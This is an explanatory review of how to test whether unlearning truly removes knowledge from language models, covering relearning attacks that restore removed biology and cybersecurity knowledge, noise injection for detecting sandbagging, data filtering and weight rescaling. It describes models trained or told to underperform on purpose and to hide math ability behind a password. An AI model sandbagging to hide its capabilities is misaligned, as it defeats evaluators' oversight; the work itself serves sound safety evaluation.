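Retraining seems to recover removed facts by reversing a change that many of them share. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on removed biology material also brought back cybersecurity knowledge, which that material is unlikely to have taught. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) took models that scored 0% on a set of removed facts and retrained them on a tenth of those facts. In the worst case, accuracy on the other nine tenths rose above 60%.

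Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Unlearning mainly changes a model's internal states along a few of the directions in which they vary most, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Their method, MCU, removes these directions from the states before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts mostly on other directions. They ran Deeb and Roger's test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 57.6%. MLP Breaking is a method that disrupts the output of one part of each layer, and CIR removes the dominant directions from the gradients.

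| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Retraining brought back 91% of the original knowledge after RMU and 20% after the best combination, measured in points above chance. That combination also barely affected the model's general knowledge.

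This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the other 80% is gone. According to Xiao and colleagues' analysis, retraining takes longer to reverse changes along the minor directions, so a longer attack might recover more. They argue that even unlimited retraining would not reliably rebuild these directions, but their argument relies on a simplified model of training. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents another robust method. Retraining on two of five topics recovered 3 of 60 answers on the other three after 200 steps, and 9 after 1,000. Deeb and Roger also tested a method designed to make fine-tuning harder. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

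Low recovery can also mean that unlearning broke the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered at most 1.2 percentage points, but a version of Zephyr-7B damaged by gradient ascent gained 17 points on the removed material while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. A tester should therefore check that the model works again after retraining before taking low recovery as a sign of removal.

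### Random noise

Retraining on held-out facts requires some of the removed answers. Noise injection, which Tice and colleagues introduced to detect sandbagging, requires only a test and permission to alter the weights. The tester adds a small random number to each weight, runs the test again and repeats this with stronger noise. In their experiments, they tried about 100 strengths in each of five rounds and calculated

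improvement ratio = (best score with noise) / (score without noise).

Random changes are very unlikely to give a model new knowledge, so they normally lower its score. But a model that underperforms on purpose has to do something extra to turn right answers into wrong ones. If the changes disrupt this before they damage the model's knowledge, its score goes up. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models doing their best, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that the researchers had told or trained to underperform.

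On multiple-choice tests, part of the rise could come from noise making the model guess. A model that went from 8% to 25% by guessing would roughly triple its score without recovering any knowledge. Guessing can't explain why noise multiplied a DeepSeek model's score on open-ended math problems by 5. That model had been trained to hide its mathematical ability unless the user gave a password.

Later results were less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that adding noise to the weights sometimes raised scores, but not reliably, and that it didn't distinguish deliberate underperformance from unintentional underperformance.

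### Models kept ignorant by filtering

These tests would be easier to interpret with models that had never learned the target. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They listed terms from texts relevant to biological weapons and removed any document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main training data. One version used a milder filter in the last stage of training, which kept flagged documents if a classifier cleared them.

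The filtered models scored lower on WMDP's biology questions, but they could have done so for reasons other than ignorance. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273. The table shows results for the milder filter with and without those 405 questions.

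| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| Shortcut questions only | 73.3% | 56.8% |
| Without shortcut questions | 43.2% | 33.9% |

The filter might also have removed many multiple-choice questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, they trained both models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples that contained none of the forbidden biology. Both gained about 2 points on the questions without shortcuts, so the gap remained. In another test, they measured the probability the models assigned to each answer separately, without listing the options. The filtered models scored at chance, so their 34% on the listed options may come from ruling out implausible answers.

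The filtered models also behaved differently from suppressed ones under further training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as models with the other safeguards could.

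### Learning Rust late

A model trained on filtered text can still quickly learn what the filter removed. In November 2026, Marosi and Antal described in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* a model with 7 billion weights whose training text contained 3% of the usual share of documents about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text.

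They then continued training the model on the unfiltered text. It closed half of its accuracy gap with the unfiltered model using 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. After further training equal to 13% of its original training, the share of its Rust programs that compiled rose from 18% to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

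The remaining 3% of Rust documents may have helped. In chess models, keeping 3% of the examples of a skill cut the later training needed by three quarters. But smaller models trained without any documents on Rust, astronomy or Chinese also caught up quickly. Of 12 such models, 11 closed half of the gap with 2% to 8% of the relevant data needed when training from scratch. A model can probably learn much of what it needs for Rust from other programming languages, so fast learning alone doesn't show that the knowledge was already in the model.

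### Comparing with a retrained reference

Deeb and Roger object to measuring relearning speed because there is usually no baseline. If knowledge returns after 100 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast or slow without knowing how long a model that never had it would take. A retrained reference model provides that baseline.

*PrivUn* (2026) made this comparison with personal data that a language model had memorized. Before any further training, the retrained reference revealed 0.02% of the data and a model unlearned with NPO revealed about 0.5%, so neither appeared to contain the data. After the same amount of fine-tuning, the reference revealed 13% and the NPO model 58%, even of data that the fine-tuning hadn't included. A test without the reference as a baseline could wrongly count 13% of the data as hidden knowledge.

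Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never practiced getting out of check with models that had learned this and then lost it. When the two started from the same level, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill. For a grammar skill in ordinary text, they needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, so having once known a skill doesn't always make relearning it much faster.

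Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found differences in both directions with models that generate images. They made one model forget the handwritten digit 1 and another forget male faces. They then trained each on 20 of the removed images for 50 steps, did the same with a retrained reference, and calculated

relative recovery = (rise in the unlearned model's share of removed images) / (rise in the reference's share).

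A value of 1 means the unlearned model recovers as much as the reference. For faces, the values were between 1.33 and 1.53 across four unlearning methods, so these models probably still held information about male faces. For the digit 1, the values were between 0.26 and 0.32 for five methods and zero for gradient ascent, which had wrecked the model's images.

Mandal and Gottwald interpret the low values for digits as successful forgetting, but a model that relearns much less than the reference also differs from an ignorant model, as does one that overshoots on its outputs. The unlearning may have made the digit harder to learn without erasing all trace of it. Each value comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

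### Rescaling the weights

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that relearning speed can change without any change in what a model knows or does. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b. It gives the same output with a = b = 1 as with a = 8 and b = 1/8, because ab = 1 in both cases.

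Training treats the two versions differently. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product ab, the gradient is gb for a and ga for b. A small step of size η therefore changes the product by about

−ηg(a² + b²).

The sum a² + b² is 2 in the first version and about 64 in the second, so the second learns about 32 times as fast at first.

The same trick works on language models. A model multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys to determine how much one token draws on another. Multiplying the query weights by a factor and dividing the key weights by the same factor leaves every product, and therefore every output, unchanged. Rosati and colleagues did this to two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained them on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions, and tested them on the other 100. They repeated each run three times.

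| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, factor of 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, factor of 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions, and the unfiltered model became slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered models' apparent resistance to fine-tuning is an artifact of how their weights are scaled.

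The results on held-out questions support a weaker conclusion. Rescaling narrowed the gap from about 15 points to 6, which could be chance with only 100 questions. The set also included the questions with shortcuts, so some of the improvement may come from learning to choose the longest answer. The attack lasted 293 steps, so it doesn't show how rescaling would affect the 10,000-step attacks that the filtered models had resisted.

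A smaller experiment shows that rescaling can reverse the result of a relearning test. Rosati and colleagues taught a small model to recognize categories of news and then tried to erase two of them. In one run, relearning took 280 steps, but only 25 after rescaling. A model that had never learned any of the categories took about 75. Judged by relearning speed, the unlearned model seemed to contain less knowledge of the erased categories than the never-taught model before rescaling, and more after it. The never-taught model is an imperfect reference, though, because a model retrained without the erased categories would still have learned the others.

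### Zero information and one step

Rosati and colleagues also constructed a model that holds no information about its target and still recovers immediately. The input x is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the same number. The model outputs ax, where a is its only weight for this task and starts at 0. The output is therefore 0 whatever the correct answer is.

The loss is half the squared error, ½(ax − x)². Since x² is always 1, this equals ½(a − 1)². At a = 0 the gradient is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then right every time. The information that the answer equals the input came from the training example.

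Conversely, a model can retain information about a secret that a test of relearning speed would miss. In another of their constructions, the model's output is a single weight that starts at 0. The model trains once on a secret answer Y, which is +1 or −1, and then on many examples whose answer is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.1Y, and each later step shrinks it by 10%. After 50 of these later steps, the weight is about 0.0005Y. Its sign still reveals Y with certainty, but retraining on Y takes practically as long as it would from 0.

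### What relearning can still show

Relearning speed is still useful evidence when the tester has a retrained reference model and the two models relearn at very different speeds. The tester needs to train both on the same data, try a range of learning rates and weight rescalings, and compare the fastest recovery found for each. Otherwise, slow relearning may reflect only the scale of the weights, and fast relearning may reflect related knowledge or a rule that is easy to learn.

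Recovering held-out facts is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on speed. The retrained model depends only on the old weights, the facts in T and random choices made during training. If none of these contains information about V, the model can't do better than guessing on V, no matter how long it trains or how the tester scales its weights. Rescaling can, however, make stored facts harder to recover in a given number of steps.

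The test requires that T give no information about V. The one-weight model would fail this condition, because training on x = +1 also teaches it the answer for x = −1. The birthdays Deeb and Roger used meet the condition, which they checked with a model that had never seen those birthdays.

Failing to recover the facts proves less than recovering them does. Deeb and Roger note that if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not bring back the others. Their test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because training a model on some tasks teaches it how to do the rest.

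To test for a skill, a tester can instead train the model on material that doesn't involve it. Marosi and Antal resumed training chess models without the moves that answer a check. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned this skill by gradient ascent put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes. In models that had never learned it, this share moved by less than 3 points. This test can also miss stored knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting*, fine-tuning on unrelated samples didn't bring back the removed knowledge, but fine-tuning on a few relevant samples did.
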